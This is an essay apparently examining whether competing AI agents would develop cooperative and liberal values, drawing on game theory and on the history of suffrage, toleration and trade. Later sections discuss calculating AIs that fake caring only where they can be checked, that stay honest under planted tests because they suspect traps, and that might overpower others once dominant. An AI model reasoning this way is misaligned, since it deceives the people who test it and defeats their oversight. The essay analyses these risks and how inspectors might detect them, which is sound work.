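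Suppose the solar AI delivers electricity every month, but the factory AI pays only every second month. The solar AI gets 3 in one month and 0 in the next, for an average of 1.5. The factory AI gets 3 and then 5, for an average of 4. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever and get 1 a month. The solar AI would rather accept this arrangement than lose the trade altogether, and the arrangement is an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least about 0.85. Equal cooperation requires only 0.5, so the unequal arrangement takes more patience, but patient agents can sustain either. The two AIs have the same options and payoffs, so the exploiter does not need to be stronger, and the roles could be reversed.

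This limits the convergence argument more than any weakness of tit for tat does. Agents may be patient, well informed and quick to punish violations, and still settle on a stable norm that is nothing like a liberal one. The theorem guarantees every player at least its fallback payoff, but this offers little to a party whose fallback is close to nothing, a particular concern when the parties are very unequal.

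Whole groups can get stuck in such arrangements. *Persistence of discrimination* (2017) revisits a model by the social scientists Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young in which randomly paired agents divide a pie. Each agent demands 30, 50 or 70 per cent. If the two demands total 100 per cent or less, both agents get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agents remember how past opponents behaved and choose their demands accordingly.

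The agents can also be given visible tags, such as blue or green, that have no effect on what they can do. In some runs with tags, one colour came to demand 70 from the other, which asked for only 30. If greens always demand 70 from blues, a blue does best by asking for 30, because it would get nothing if it asked for 50. A green that expects blues to ask for 30 would only lose by demanding less than 70. No agent can do better by changing its demand alone, so the result is a caste system sustained only by everyone's expectations. Among AIs, the tag could be a version number or the name of the company that built them.

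### Which norms evolution favours

The folk theorem shows which norms could last, but not which are likely to arise. The philosopher Brian Skyrms and others have tried to find out which are likely by simulating populations in which more successful strategies spread. O'Connor reports that in the pie-dividing game without tags, populations are more likely to evolve equal demands than unequal ones. Skyrms and the economist Ken Binmore, among others, think this tendency partly explains human ideas of justice.

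Equal division has an advantage because two agents who each demand more than half get nothing when they meet. Suppose the pie is 10 units, three-sevenths of the population demand 3, and the rest demand 7. An agent demanding 3 always gets it. An agent demanding 7 gets it only when it meets an agent demanding 3, three times in seven, so it also averages 3. This mixture is stable, since a newcomer demanding 5 would average only about 2.1. But about a third of all meetings are between two agents demanding 7, so everyone averages 3 instead of the 5 they would get if they all demanded 5.

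Tags remove this disadvantage. If greens demand 7 from blues and blues demand 3 from greens, their demands don't clash and no pie is wasted. The result in favour of fairness therefore depends on agents being unable to tell in advance who will give way. O'Connor herself qualifies this result, citing her book *The Origins of Unfairness* and a 1998 paper in which Justin D'Arms, Robert Batterman and Krzysztof Górny doubted that Skyrms's account was robust. One reason for doubt is that the outcome depends on who meets whom. Fairness spreads more easily if fair agents tend to meet each other, but greed also does better if greedy agents can avoid each other and seek out modest ones.

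Young's results suggest that equal division may also win in the very long run, as occasional mistakes move populations away from other arrangements. But *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of economic theory, reports an argument that "metastable" norms, which can last for ages without being permanent, may be discriminatory and unequal. Such a norm will probably collapse eventually, but that would be little help to the agents living under it.

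Competition between groups could also select among norms. Binmore argues in *Natural Justice* (2005) that fairness helps a group settle on one of the many equilibria the folk theorem allows, and that groups which settled on productive ones did better than the rest. But productive norms need not divide the gains equally. A 7–3 split distributes all of the gains, just as a 5–5 split does, so competition between groups wouldn't favor the equal split unless inequality made a group less productive or easier to defeat.

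Evolution does not reliably lead even to the productive norms. In the stag hunt, another standard game, two hunters who go after a stag together get 3 each, a hunter who goes after a hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes after a stag alone gets nothing. Both would be better off hunting stag, but the risk is worth taking only if the other hunter is more than two-thirds likely to join in. O'Connor notes that populations in such models often move more easily from stag to hare than from hare to stag. Stag hunters do better when they can communicate, choose their partners or keep meeting the same neighbours.

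Being able to choose partners may also make agents fairer. *Evolution of favoritism and group fairness in a co-evolving three-person ultimatum game* (2016) modelled a proposer who divides a sum with two responders and can favour one of them. Proposers evolved to make fair offers to both responders when agents had many opportunities to switch partners, and to favour one when they had few. This is a single model, but the mechanism is plausible, since an agent that can easily leave is harder to exploit. A solar AI with twenty possible customers would have little reason to keep supplying one that paid only every second month, but it might accept those terms indefinitely if it could sell to only one factory.

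## Cooperating because it pays and cooperating because one cares

An agent can satisfy every condition for cooperation in a repeated game without valuing cooperation. Premise 4 of the convergence argument is the stronger claim that agents come to value the practices that sustain cooperation. If that premise is false, a society of AIs could trade honestly for centuries even though every member would break a promise once it benefited from doing so.

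### Habits and friendships

The commenter who compared Millidge's argument with Schmidhuber's mistake also objects to this step. The commenter thinks Millidge treats two distinctions as one: the distinction between internalized and instrumental cooperation, and the distinction between working out a useful course of action once and then repeating it, and working it out again every time. Repeating an action out of habit saves effort, but it doesn't mean valuing the action for its own sake, and the habit can change when a better option appears. The commenter gives the example of a type of appointment calendar, used for five years and dropped soon after someone suggested a better one.

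On this view, an AI that cooperates out of habit is barely safer than one that calculates every move. If cooperation stops being useful, the calculating AI betrays its allies at once, and the habitual cooperator betrays them a little later, when the idea occurs to it. But someone who values a friend does not drop the friend on finding that the friendship no longer brings any advantage. The commenter wants this kind of friendship to exist in the distant future, and doesn't much mind which of the other two kinds of cooperation exists alongside it.

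The distinction is sound, but some human norms are hard to classify. Children mostly learn not to steal without learning the reasons for the rule, so they can't easily notice when those reasons no longer apply. As adults, many would feel guilty about a theft that nobody could discover. On Millidge's account, the rule began as a means to an end, but these people now follow it for its own sake, whereas people follow a calendar only because it is useful.

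Whether an agent keeps cooperating therefore depends mainly on why it follows a cooperative rule. If it follows the rule because it believes doing so gets it what it wants, it will revise that belief whenever the evidence changes. But if following the rule is one of its final goals, it will normally protect that goal, as Bostrom argues agents do. Training might build such a goal into an AI, as evolution built affection into humans.

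### Rules as a substitute for calculation

Beren Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the published transcript of his talk, lists limited computing power among the conditions under which values like ours evolve. He uses this limit to explain why humans have fixed rules. In principle, a person could work out for every unattended purse whether they would gain by taking it, estimating who might be watching, how the owner would react and what the neighbours would think later. Nobody can do this all day, so people follow the rule "do not steal", which gives the right answer nearly every time.

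A small example shows when such a rule is worth having. Suppose the factory AI makes 100 deals a month, and in one of them cheating would bring it 20 extra units, after allowing for all the consequences. It can find that deal only by analysing every deal, at a cost of 1 unit each. Analysis would cost 100 units and gain 20, so the AI does better to deal honestly every time. If cheaper computing reduces the cost to 0.1 units a deal, analysis costs only 10 units and the AI does better to calculate. In general, calculating pays when

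c < f × g,

where c is the cost of analysing one case, f is the share of cases in which defecting pays, and g is the average gain in those cases.

Agents therefore have less use for rules as c falls, which is why Millidge thinks AIs that can calculate every case might cooperate without values. So even on his account, premise 4 holds only for AIs whose reasoning is limited compared with the problems they face.

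That limit could last a long time. Deciding whether to cheat is hard mostly because it requires predicting how others will respond, and in a society of AIs the others become more capable too. An AI that can easily outthink a human shopkeeper may find another AI as hard to predict as people find each other, so faster computers might do little to reduce c.

However, the same condition implies that rules of this kind will fail when the stakes are high. If defecting would gain an AI a million units, it is worth spending 1 unit on analysis even if defecting is the better choice in only one case in 100,000. An AI that follows rules only to save the effort of analysis will therefore be honest about small matters such as its electricity bill, but it will consider defecting when it has a chance to seize control of the whole economy.

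### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that even a purely self-interested agent can have reason to stop looking for chances to cheat. If so, a more capable agent may keep the commitment to cooperate that the argument so far suggested it would discard. Suppose two AIs will trade once, will never meet again, and know that nobody else will hear about the deal. A "straightforward maximizer" makes whichever choice is best for it at the time, so it cheats. A "constrained maximizer" keeps to an arrangement that benefits both sides if it expects the other side to do the same, and otherwise it cheats too.

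In a repeated game, a straightforward maximizer and a constrained maximizer might both play tit for tat, and an observer could not tell them apart. But if both players know which round is the last, the straightforward maximizer defects in that round, while the constrained maximizer still cooperates if it expects its partner to be a constrained maximizer too.

The constrained maximizer gives up the gains from cheating, but it can make deals that others would refuse to make with a cheat. This works only if others can tell what kind of agent it is. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning they can judge each other's dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. He then worked out how good their judgment has to be.

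In his example, an agent gets 1 if it defects while the other cooperates, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if both defect, and 0 if it cooperates while the other defects. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, with probability p they recognize each other and cooperate, and otherwise both defect. When one meets a straightforward maximizer, with probability q it mistakes the other for a constrained maximizer and cooperates while the other defects, and otherwise both defect.

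Mutual defection gives everyone 1/3, so it is easiest to count gains and losses from there. A constrained maximizer gains 1/3 when it meets and recognizes another one, and loses 1/3 when a cheat fools it. On average it gets

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximizer gains 2/3 when it fools a constrained maximizer, and otherwise gets 1/3. On average it gets

1/3 + 2rq/3.

The constrained maximizer does better if rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq, which simplifies to rp > (1 + r)q, or

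p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population are constrained maximizers, r is 1/2 and p/q must be more than 3. For instance, suppose they recognize each other two times in three and cheats fool them one time in five. Then p/q is about 3.3, and constrained maximizers average 0.411 while straightforward maximizers average 0.400. (With the letters used earlier for the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, the general condition is p/q > (T − P)/(R − P) + (1 − r)(P − S)/(r(R − P)). With the solar and factory AIs' payoffs and r at 1/2, the threshold is 2.5.)

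The threshold falls as constrained maximizers become more common. In Gauthier's example, p/q must exceed 11 when they make up a tenth of the population, but only slightly more than 2 when they make up nearly all of it. If p/q is 4, they do better than cheats when they are more than a third of the population, and worse below that. A society of constrained maximizers could therefore be stable, but a few of them among cheats would do badly because they would seldom meet each other.

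In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) refines the model by allowing for accidental exploitation and examining the limits on the values for the agents' translucency. He then objects that Gauthier's argument may apply only to a single agent entering a population of simple rule-followers, and not to a population of rational agents. The formula does take r as given, but if all the agents are choosing their dispositions, r depends on what they choose. Each agent then has to guess what the others will do, and an AI that expects to meet mostly cheats has good reason to become one.

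Another difficulty is getting from having a disposition to acting on it. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument that it is rational to acquire the disposition because it brings an agent the most utility it can get in dealing with others who have it, and that once the agent has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. But suppose the solar AI sends its electricity first. The factory AI then already has everything its disposition could gain it from this deal, and by its original standards it would now do better not to pay.

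Philosophers can dispute whether paying would be rational, but asking whether the factory AI can still drop the disposition at that point is more useful for predicting what it will do. If it can, the solar AI should expect it to, and shouldn't send the electricity. The commitment holds if the factory AI has changed its goals so that it wants to pay, or has made itself unable to change its mind quickly. A constrained maximizer therefore has to bind itself in a way that others can see.

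A constrained maximizer can keep a binding commitment to a partner without caring about the partner's welfare. Gauthier suggested that people who cooperate on fair terms come to take an interest in each other, especially when they do something together that none of them could do alone, such as playing in an orchestra. This is true of many people, but an unaligned AI might lack the psychology that makes it happen.

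### Frank on emotions

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions bind people in roughly the way Gauthier's argument requires. If a man would feel terrible about cheating his business partner, he has a reason to stay honest even when nobody could find out. A partner who can see this can safely trust him with money. Anger makes threats believable in the same way. In one of Frank's examples, a thief considers stealing a $200 briefcase, and the owner would lose $300 in earnings by going to court to get it back. A calculating owner would let the matter drop, but if the owner is known for losing his temper over such things, the thief leaves the briefcase alone.

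Frank's theory is a better answer to the commenter on Millidge's talk than Gauthier's is. In it, the material advantage is a side effect of affection or guilt. The theory also explains how caring could survive among agents clever enough to notice every chance to cheat, since people avoid giving such chances to anyone who would take them.

Frank's argument depends on whether others can see the emotion. He pointed to signs that are hard to fake, such as blushing. In an experiment he published with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993, people talked for half an hour before playing a single prisoner's dilemma, and predicted better than chance what their partners would do. This supports the idea that people are translucent, but it does not show that cheats usually fail.

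Frank also argued that cheats would never quite disappear if checking people takes effort. Suppose an honest agent gains 4 units from trading with another honest agent and 0 from trading with a cheat, and an inspection that reliably finds an honest partner uses up 1 unit. An honest agent that always inspects gets 3, while one that never inspects gets an average of 4 times the fraction of agents that are honest. That average is more than 3 when over three-quarters of the population are honest. Honest agents then stop inspecting, and cheats prosper until inspection is worthwhile again.

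### Danielson's artificial agents

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson tested Gauthier's idea with simple computer programs that played the prisoner's dilemma. The programs could read each other's code, which made them transparent rather than translucent. His version of the constrained maximizer was a conditional cooperator, which cooperates with any agent that will cooperate with it.

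Danielson argued that another program, the reciprocal cooperator, does better. It cooperates only when its partner's cooperation depends on its doing so, and defects if the partner would cooperate anyway. With the solar and factory AIs' payoffs, both programs get 3 against agents like themselves and 1 against a cheat. Against an agent that always cooperates, the conditional cooperator gets 3 and the reciprocal cooperator gets 5.

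This counts against premise 4. Even when the agents knew each other's dispositions perfectly, the most successful ones cooperated with partners who insisted on it and exploited the rest. An AI that cared about its partners would treat the trusting ones well too, and would do worse as a result. But Danielson's programs were very simple, and exploiters might lose this advantage in a society where others notice how they treat trusting partners and refuse to deal with them.

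### Real dispositions and good imitations

Caring helps an agent compete only if others can observe its motives but not everything it does. If they could see and punish every act of cheating, a calculating AI would behave as well as a caring one and gain just as much. If nobody could see motives, a caring AI would pass up chances to gain by cheating and get no credit for it. Small human communities meet both conditions fairly closely, because people know each other's characters well but cannot watch each other all day.

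Millidge speculates that AIs might be able to read the internal representations of each other's neural networks, and monitor each other so well that deception hardly ever works. He expects this to produce a "hyper-cooperative world" in which many human values disappear because nobody needs them to prevent defection, and he adds that this may be a good thing. Greater transparency could thus make AIs behave better while removing the pressure that might have led them to care about others.

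If AIs can only partly see each other's motives, they have to rely on signs, and competition favours whatever produces the right signs. Suppose constrained maximizers show some sign of trustworthiness 90% of the time and trust any agent that shows it. Two of them will recognize each other 81% of the time (p). If cheats show the sign 20% of the time (q), p/q is about 4, which is above Gauthier's threshold of 3 for an evenly divided population. If they learn to show it 30% of the time, p/q falls to 2.7 and cheats do better.

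An AI that really cares about others has some advantage over one that imitates caring. The imitator needs one set of plans to show others and another to act on, which takes extra effort and gives inspectors something to find. As inspectors check more situations, a successful imitator also has to behave like a caring agent in more of them. An AI that did so in every possible situation would be as safe to deal with as one that cares, so the danger comes from AIs that do so only in the situations others can check.

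### When one AI can overpower the rest

Suppose two AIs have run solar farms for ten years. Neither has missed a delivery, and both have reported faults in their customers' favour. One behaves this way out of self-interest, and the other because it cares about its customers. Then one of them develops a technology that would let it overpower everyone else combined, and the customers don't know whether it is the one that cares about them.

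Carlsmith calls the quality the customers hope for niceness, by which he means giving some weight to other agents' preferences for their own sake. He discusses a thought experiment in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens whose society he would want to change. Fridman eventually agreed that he would not simply slaughter the aliens to escape. A caring solar AI would similarly have a reason to spare its customers even when it no longer needed them. The calculating AI would have lost its reason to treat them well. A constrained maximizer might complete its existing contracts and then refuse new ones, since it could now get more by taking what it wanted.

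The customers could learn almost nothing from the ten-year record about whether an AI was caring or calculating. By Bayes' rule, evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it was more likely under the first. Both AIs were almost certain to behave well while they depended on others, so a customer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a given AI was calculating should still think so. To learn more, the customers would need to see the AIs in situations where a caring agent and a calculating one would act differently.

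The customers could have created such situations by planting temptations, such as a meter fault that seemed impossible to detect. But a careful, calculating AI would suspect a trap. If it stood to gain 10 units by cheating and lose 1,000 if exposed, it would stay honest whenever it thought the chance of a test was above about 1%. Planted temptations would therefore mostly catch careless or impatient AIs. The customers also could not easily stage the temptation that matters most, a chance to overpower everyone, because they would have to convince a very capable AI that the chance was real.

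We would learn more from how the AIs treated customers with different amounts of bargaining power. If an AI supplies a factory that loses its only other supplier, a calculating AI has reason to raise its price, while a caring AI may leave the price alone. Over thousands of contracts, this pattern would be hard to miss. A patient calculating AI could hide its motives by being generous to weak customers, but it would have to give up income for years to do so. Generosity would therefore be some evidence of caring, though weaker if the AI expected to become powerful and could do without the income until then.

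Inspectors who could read an AI's reasoning would have a more direct test. They could check whether the AI counts harm to customers against a plan in itself, or only because the harm would interfere with its other goals. They could also copy the AI, change the copy's estimate of its own power, and see whether its plans for its customers changed. This might work even if the AI would recognize a staged situation, but the inspectors would need to understand its internal workings very well. They would also have to run the test before the AI gained its advantage, because afterward it could refuse.

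## What made human societies liberal

Premise 5 is that liberal norms let the largest groups of agents with different aims work together. Humans are the only case we can test it on, and most of human history doesn't support it. Rome and imperial China each organized tens of millions of people without secure individual rights. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, the archaeologist and historian Ian Morris points out that most people now approve of democracy and gender equality and disapprove of violence and great inequality of wealth, but for 10,000 years before the nineteenth century most people thought the opposite. Any explanation of liberal norms therefore has to identify what changed.

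### Energy

Morris thinks the change came from how societies get their energy. In his account, each source of energy limits which kinds of society can succeed, and each kind of society rewards particular values. Foragers move around and can store little, so they gain from sharing food and from resisting anyone who tries to give orders. Farming societies needed people to clear land, dig canals and guard harvests. Societies with strict hierarchies did this better, so farmers came to regard kings and obedient wives as natural. Societies that burn fossil fuels need educated, mobile workers and many customers, which favours treating people as equals.

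This is the broadest of the explanations, and it fits the long run fairly well. It is worse at explaining why Britain and the Soviet Union had such different politics when both ran on coal. The timing also fits only loosely, since England's Toleration Act of 1689 and the United States Bill of Rights of 1791 both came before steam engines did much of the world's work.

Morris's theory agrees with the convergence argument that competition selects among values, but it implies that liberal values suit one stage of economic history rather than large societies in general. Morris thinks another energy revolution could make today's most cherished values useless.

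### The threat of revolt

People in power usually have little reason to share it. When nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote, they could expect those men to vote for higher taxes on the rich. British taxes did rise, from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% by 1927. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution and could not prevent one just by promising money.

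The promise fails because threats of revolt come and go. Suppose the poor get 10 units a year, or 14 if the rich give them as much as possible. A revolution would destroy some of the wealth, leaving the poor with 12 a year forever. If each year counts for 0.9 as much as the year before, revolution is worth 12/(1 − 0.9) = 120 to the poor. The vote is worth 140, because it lets them set taxes and get 14 every year.

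If the rich keep power, they will pay the extra 4 units only in years when the poor could revolt. Let q be the probability that any given year is like that. In a year when the poor could revolt, the promise is worth

140 − 36(1 − q),

where 36 is the present value of losing 4 units in every later year. If q is 0.1, the promise is worth only 107.6, so the poor revolt unless they get the vote. If q is 0.5, it is worth 122, and they accept the money. The dividing line is at about 0.44.

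If the poor threaten revolution often, the elite's promise to keep giving them money is believable, and this can make it less necessary to give them the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state in the nineteenth century but no real democracy until 1919.

Acemoglu and Robinson's historical evidence is strongest for Britain. The Swing Riots of 1830 came shortly before the reform of 1832, and the Hyde Park riots of 1866 shortly before the reform of 1867. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, said that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution" and that nobody was more opposed to universal suffrage than he was. Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that changing values among the elite would not explain the timing, because Europeans had been reading Rousseau and Paine for decades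 before most of these reforms. They make an exception for women's suffrage in Britain, which they attribute mostly to changing social values.

Unrest and reform might still have had a common cause, such as a weak government. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2011) gets around this problem by looking at revolutions in other countries, which could frighten a government but weren't caused by its own politics. It covers 12 western European countries between 1820 and 1938. One more revolution elsewhere in Europe increased the share of potential voters who could vote by just under 2 percentage points at first, and by about 33 points in the long run. The long-run figure is much less certain because it depends on how long the effects of each reform last in the model. Nearby revolutions had a larger effect than distant ones, which suggests that governments were reacting to the threat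 and not just to the mood of the time.

In this account, people gained rights because the elite shared power to avoid an alternative that was worse for them. The explanation does not require liberal societies to have beaten their rivals or anyone to have become more tolerant.

### Work, taxes and soldiers

People can also put pressure on a government by working badly, hiding their income or refusing to fight. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues developed a related idea, selectorate theory, which Goldstein and Salib explain in *Liberalism Forever*. A leader who needs only a few supporters can buy their loyalty with private rewards, such as estates, but one who needs millions finds it cheaper to provide things everybody can use, such as roads and schools.

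War can increase the number of people a government needs. Swedish campaigners for the vote used the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote," and Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after many had fought without it. Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that war triggered reforms. But Stalin also needed millions of soldiers and workers, and he got them largely through fear and patriotism.

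The history of serfdom shows that a society can need workers without giving them freedom. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century and made labour scarce. In western Europe, the surviving peasants used this to obtain better terms, and serfdom declined. In much of eastern Europe, landlords who were short of labour eventually tied peasants to the land. Scarcity gives workers bargaining power, but it also gives others more reason to enslave them. Their value protects them only if force is difficult or ineffective. Force is less effective when effort is hard to monitor. An overseer can see whether a field hand is digging, but can't easily tell whether an engineer is thinking hard about a problem.

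### Wars nobody could win

Europeans fought over religion for more than a century after the Reformation, and many historians think toleration began because neither side could win. Suppose each of two churches gains 10 units if it can impose its faith on the other, and loses 10 if the other does so. War uses up 6 units for each side, while toleration gives both 0. If p is a church's chance of winning, war is worth

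10p − 10(1 − p) − 6 = 20p − 16,

so it fights only if p is above 0.8. Two evenly matched churches would therefore be better off tolerating each other, even if both consider toleration sinful.

France is a good test because the balance of power later changed. After decades of civil war, the Edict of Nantes (1598) allowed the Protestant minority to worship in certain places and keep fortified towns. The crown took away their strongholds in the 1620s, and Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685. Protestants lost their rights after they lost the power to defend them, as one would expect if toleration had been instrumental.

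In other places, toleration outlasted the balance of power. The philosopher John Rawls used this history to distinguish a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side would break if it were strong enough, from a settlement that people support for moral reasons. He thought the first could develop into the second as people grew up under the truce and found that it worked. Premise 4 requires the same change, from cooperating out of self-interest to valuing cooperation itself. The French case shows that a truce can end before this change is complete.

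Stalemate also protects only the groups that can fight. The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, gave legal protection to Catholics, Lutherans and Calvinists in the Holy Roman Empire. Smaller groups such as the Anabaptists, who had no armies, got none.

### Commerce

The explanation closest to premise 5 is that people learn to treat strangers fairly by trading with them. Montesquieu wrote in the eighteenth century that commerce "polishes and softens barbaric ways," an idea known as *doux commerce*, or gentle commerce. People who live mainly among relatives can rely on family loyalty, but a merchant who buys from strangers does better if both sides follow rules that apply to everyone.

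The best-known test, *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005), used the ultimatum game to study 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and small farmers. The experimenter gives one player a sum of money, and that player offers a share to a second player, who can accept the split or refuse it and leave both with nothing. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish first player who expected this would offer as little as possible.

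Each of the 564 pairs played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. University students' average offer is usually 40–45%. In these societies, the average offer ranged from about 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who live mostly as independent families, to about 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. No group behaved as the selfish model predicts.

Differences in market integration and in how much people's livelihoods depended on working with others outside their immediate family together accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers between societies. Societies with more market integration made higher offers.

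This evidence for gentle commerce is weaker than it first appears. The index of market integration also included the size of settlements and the complexity of political life, so the effect may not come from trade alone. Within most groups, people who had more contact with markets did not make higher offers. In six groups, for example, those who worked for wages offered about the same as those who did not. Henrich and colleagues also say they can't tell whether markets made people fair or fair societies developed markets.

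Later studies have filled some of these gaps. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* reports that, across 24 societies in two projects, people in more market-integrated societies shared more equally with strangers, even when nobody could punish them. Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022) describes experiments with 543 people in 13 Greenland villages that compared neighbours with different amounts of contact with markets. Those who took part in markets behaved more morally towards anonymous strangers, while the others treated people from their own village better than outsiders.

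Historical evidence also links trade to tolerance. Benjamin Enke's *Market exposure and human morality* (2023) analysed the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. The more often a group's stories mentioned trade and money, the more often they mentioned ideas such as fairness and tolerance, relative to ideas such as family and obedience. The pattern held even between groups less than 100 kilometres apart, although counting words doesn't show whether a story praises fairness or mocks it. The best evidence that trade is a cause comes from Posch and Raz's *Doux Commerce*, which studied the United States between 1850 and 1920. As railroads and growing populations gave counties better access to markets, their residents became more tolerant and more trusting of strangers. Migrants to such counties quickly changed in the same way.

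Trade may change whom people cooperate with more than how much they cooperate. Henrich suggests that low offers in small societies reflect loyalty to family and friends over strangers rather than selfishness. *Large-scale cooperation driven by reputation, not fear of divine punishment* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that people in small, stable communities in northwestern China gave away more money than people in larger, less stable ones. The study compared communities by size rather than trade, but it gives reason to doubt that people become more generous overall as societies grow.

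### Did liberal values spread because they are true?

All of these explanations treat liberal values as a response to circumstances. The philosopher Michael Huemer is a moral realist, which means he thinks some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. In "A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics" (2016), he argues instead that liberal values spread because people gradually discovered that these values were correct, somewhat as people discovered that the earth goes around the sun.

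His main evidence is that attitudes in many countries have moved in the same direction on many subjects, including slavery, torture, conquest and the position of women. He thinks we should expect moral beliefs to converge like this if people are slowly overcoming their biases and seeing the truth, but to drift in different directions if they are products of local culture.

A debunking explanation accounts for a belief without assuming that it is true. For example, if a man believes his team is the best because he grew up near its stadium, his belief isn't evidence of how good the team is. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster replied to Huemer with such an explanation in 2020, arguing that social and economic changes, among other causes, can explain the trend better than moral discovery can. Enke similarly describes an emerging view among researchers that differences in how far people extend moral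 concern partly reflect what helped their societies cooperate in production. A common cause such as trade or education could move attitudes to slavery, torture and women in the same direction without anyone discovering a moral truth.

Britain's campaign against the slave trade is probably Huemer's best case. Britain banned its own trade in 1807 and then spent decades suppressing other countries'. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign cost nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years. Enslaved Africans could not have forced Britain to do this and had nothing to offer in return, so the campaign is hard to explain as a bargain.

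The campaign shows that people can care about strangers enough to make large sacrifices for them, but not that they cared because they had discovered a truth, since people also made enormous sacrifices for opposing sides in the wars of religion. Perhaps the British had learned to value fairness through trade, law and religion, and some of them then applied that value consistently. Goldstein and Salib similarly say that open debate favours moral progress if it tends towards truth and not merely towards ideas that spread well.

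The debunking explanations seem stronger overall, because they fit both the timing of reforms and the cases in which people lost rights along with their power. Huemer can attribute such reversals to bias and self-interest, but then his theory does little to predict when they will occur. If he is right, though, liberal values could extend to people with no bargaining power, which explanations based on power give little reason to expect.

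### Four hard cases

The Dutch Republic was among the most commercial and tolerant societies in seventeenth-century Europe, yet Dutch ships carried more than half a million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. Ships from Britain, another trading empire, carried more than three million. The merchants relied on credit, insurance and contracts, so they had to deal honestly with one another. But they treated the Africans as goods and didn't need their trust. This is strong evidence against the claim that trade makes people tolerant in general. At most, it makes traders tolerant of people whose willing cooperation they need.

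The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, a French sugar colony in the Caribbean, gained bargaining power by revolting in 1791, and France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794. In 1802 Napoleon sent troops to restore it. They succeeded in Guadeloupe but lost in Saint-Domingue, which became independent as Haiti. Napoleon's government had the same values in both places, but it could restore slavery only where its troops won.

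In 1959, the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued that economic development tends to bring democracy. *Democracy, Democratization, Institutions, and Inequality* (2025) contrasts this with Acemoglu and Robinson's view that whether it does depends on institutions, inequality and the strategies of elites. Singapore is rich, and its trade is worth about three times its annual output. Its government enforces contracts and protects several religions, but one party has governed since 1959 and the state restricts protest. Commerce may therefore support some liberal norms without supporting others.

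Elites can reduce the pressure for democracy in other ways. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter, partly because they feared communist revolt, and neither became a democracy until decades later. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, oil and gas provide much of the government's income and foreigners do most of the work. The rulers therefore depend much less on their citizens' taxes, and they can deport foreign workers who cause trouble.

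Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model assumes that elites cannot take back the vote once they have extended it, but sometimes they do. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, removed 2.8 million men from the rolls in 1850, and had a coup the following year. In the American South, Black men voted in large numbers after the Civil War while federal troops protected them. The last troops withdrew from this role in 1877, and Southern states later excluded most Black voters. Louisiana had more than 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and fewer than 1,500 in 1904.

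This happened in the same decades that railroads, according to Posch and Raz, made Americans more tolerant. Both can be true, because a county can become more tolerant than it would otherwise have been while its state takes away people's rights. But the effect of trade was clearly too weak to protect a minority that had lost its armed protection.

Animals cannot sign contracts, vote or organize a revolt. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, most of them chickens, and the growth of markets has increased the number. Selling animals gives farmers a reason to keep them alive and growing, but not to treat them well.

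Even so, many people care about animals. The European Union has banned the smallest type of cage for laying hens since 2012, even though the ban raised the price of eggs and hens had no influence over the decision. People in a liberal society can therefore care about the powerless, but this concern has been much weaker than their concern for those who can bargain.

### Conditions the explanations share

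Human history supports a narrower version of premise 5. Liberal norms can help very different people work together, but people have usually extended them to those who could insist on them. Four conditions recur in explanations of how societies became liberal, though the emphasis varies. These conditions make liberal norms more likely but don't guarantee them, and whether AIs would meet them is a separate question.

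- **Rough equality of force.** No group can defeat the others cheaply, as with the Catholics and Protestants of the Holy Roman Empire.
- **Dependence on many people's willing work.** Those in power need the skill, taxes or military service of a large part of the population, and cannot easily replace them.
- **Costly suppression.** Holding people down costs the powerful more than sharing wealth or rights with them.
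- **Gains from dealing with strangers.** People can get more by trading with outsiders than by staying within their own family or group, or by robbing the outsiders.

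## How AI societies would differ from human ones

Human societies mostly became liberal where no group could easily overpower the rest and the powerful needed many people's willing work. Millidge's conditions for cooperative values to evolve overlap with these. Many agents should have roughly equal power, and most of their dealings should be positive-sum, meaning both sides can gain. They should be able to communicate well, remember how others behaved, and punish cheats. But he thinks agents who never had to worry about cheating, or who could calculate the best response to every situation, would have little need for values.

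AIs might meet some of these conditions better than people do and fail to meet others. The table shows how each main difference would likely affect cooperation and liberal norms, listed separately because a society can have one without the other.

| Difference from humans | Cooperation | Liberal norms |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps in power | Hurts | Hurts |
| Single-minded goals | Hurts | Hurts |
| Long horizons | Mostly helps | Uncertain |
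| Cheap calculation | Mixed | Hurts |
| Minds that others can inspect | Helps | Uncertain |
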